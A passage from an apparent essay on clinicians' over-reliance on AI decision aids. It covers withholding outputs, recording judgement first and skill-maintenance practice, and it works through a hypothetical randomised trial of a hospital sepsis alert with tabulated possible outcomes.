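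Withholding outputs is suitable only where a delay does little harm, such as with a reminder about a routine blood test. Clinicians should know that the system withholds some outputs, because otherwise they may take silence to mean that all is well. Knowing this may also keep them more alert. Trials have withheld alerts for a limited time, as Penda did with its silent group. Leora Horwitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that NYU Langone Health in New York had made quick randomised tests a normal part of improving care, including tests of the wording of prompts. Permanent withholding is still mostly a proposal. If it fails, the most likely reason is that managers will stop it after the first bad outcome in a patient whose output was hidden, whether or not the output would have helped.

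Hospitals can also have clinicians record their own judgement before the tool's output appears. This shows the hospital how often the tool changes their minds, and it makes them think about the patient first. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. Those who committed to a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a judgement first can therefore reduce deference without improving decisions, so it makes most sense for a tool that staff follow too readily.

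Clinicians also have to follow the procedure. American regulators approved early mammography software for use only after the radiologist had read the images unaided. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues found that radiologists who read some mammograms with such software and some without it detected a smaller share of cancers when they used it. The study doesn't show why, but some may have hurried the first reading because they knew a second check was coming. A timestamp on the first judgement would show whether anyone recorded one, but not how carefully they made it, since a nurse can type "no sepsis" as fast as she can dismiss an alert.

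Neither method maintains the skills of someone who always has the tool available. Other industries require a minimum amount of practice, as airlines do for manual flying. Gan and Gan describe a stricter American rule for nuclear reactor operators, who keep an active licence only if they work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts as an operator each quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. All operators also take an operating test every year.

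A hospital could set aside some colonoscopy lists without AI, or give nurses simulated patients to assess without the sepsis score. Gan and Gan's model suggests starting before there is a problem. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and training takes four periods to have an effect, their skill must start about 37% above the hospital's minimum to avoid falling below it in the meantime. They cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted manual flying better than total experience did, which gives some support for regular short sessions. No one seems to have tested whether such sessions preserve clinicians' ability to catch a decision aid's errors. Practice in a quiet classroom may also do little for a nurse's judgement on a busy ward.

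### A worked example with a sepsis alert

A hypothetical hospital has twelve wards and a sepsis alert that recommends blood cultures, antibiotics and a large volume of fluid within an hour. The initial compliance target was 85%. Staff exceeded it, so the quality lead raised it to 90% and then to 95% within eighteen months. Independent reviewers now find that 12% of the alert's recommendations are wrong for the patient, often because the patient has heart or kidney failure. To reach 95%, staff have to follow at least seven of every twelve wrong recommendations.

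The hospital chooses two interventions. The first is a protected override with a one-line reason, which should weaken the effect of enforcement on compliance. The second replaces the target with the 83% to 93% band, which should weaken the effect of compliance on enforcement. It divides the wards at random into three groups of four:

| Wards | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
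|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Old rules | Protected override | Both | Both |
| Group B | Old rules | Band | Both | Both |
| Group C | Old rules | Old rules | Old rules | Both |

In months 4 to 6 the hospital can compare each intervention with the old rules, and in months 7 to 9 it can compare wards that have both interventions with wards that have neither. Every ward eventually gets both. Managers of Group C have to agree not to start early, or they will blur the comparison, as some regional managers did at the VHA.

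Each group has 600 alerts a quarter, of which about 72 are wrong and 528 right. Reviewers read all of them without knowing which ward or month each came from. At five minutes a record, this takes 50 hours per group each quarter. Sampling would save little time, because reviewers would need about 490 accepted alerts from each period for an 80% chance of noticing if the share of wrong ones halved. Managers log every query about an override, and clinicians report in an anonymous survey whether anyone has questioned them about one.

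The hospital also agrees to suspend the change and investigate if patients with confirmed sepsis in Group A or B begin to wait clearly longer for antibiotics than those in Group C.

The next table gives Group A's figures before the change and four results it might see in months 7 to 9.

| Measure | Before | Success | Habit remains | Careless overriding | Informal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
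| Compliance rate | 95% | 90% | 94% | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong outputs followed (of 72) | 58 | 29 | 55 | 50 | 57 |
| Right outputs overridden (of 528) | 16 | 20 | 19 | 100 | 15 |
| Queries that managers log | 24 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Clinicians who report being questioned | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 38% |

In the successful case, staff follow 29 fewer wrong outputs and override 4 more right ones. Patients gain from this unless overriding a right output does more than about seven times as much harm as following a wrong one. That is possible with sepsis, so the hospital has to look at how the four patients fared and not just count them. It should also subtract any change in Group C. If staff there went from following 58 wrong outputs to following 54 with no intervention, the new rules account for only 25 of the 29.

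If staff still follow nearly every output out of habit after the pressure has gone, fear was probably not the main cause. The hospital should then try having them record their own judgement before seeing the aid's output, or practise without the aid. If staff instead begin overriding the aid carelessly, they had been following many correct outputs only because of the pressure, and the hospital needs to restore some of it, perhaps as a call from a senior colleague.

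Informal pressure is the easiest result to miss. In this case, managers log almost no queries, as the new policy requires, but clinicians report being questioned nearly as often as before. Perhaps a charge nurse now asks about overrides at the end of the shift, or the band is official policy but everyone still talks about 95%. Staff may also accept the alert and then quietly cancel the fluids, so the hospital should count orders cancelled within the hour. More formal rules would probably not help. The hospital has to find out who is asking and why that person still thinks high compliance is part of the job.

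Even a success in month 9 is provisional, because a few months of figures can't show where a loop will settle. The hospital should keep all five measures going for at least another year. The best evidence will be how the quality lead responds when a ward drifts up to 93% or Medicare publishes a poor sepsis score. The link from compliance to enforcement has probably weakened if she asks the reviewers for a new sample, but not if she proposes a target of 95%.
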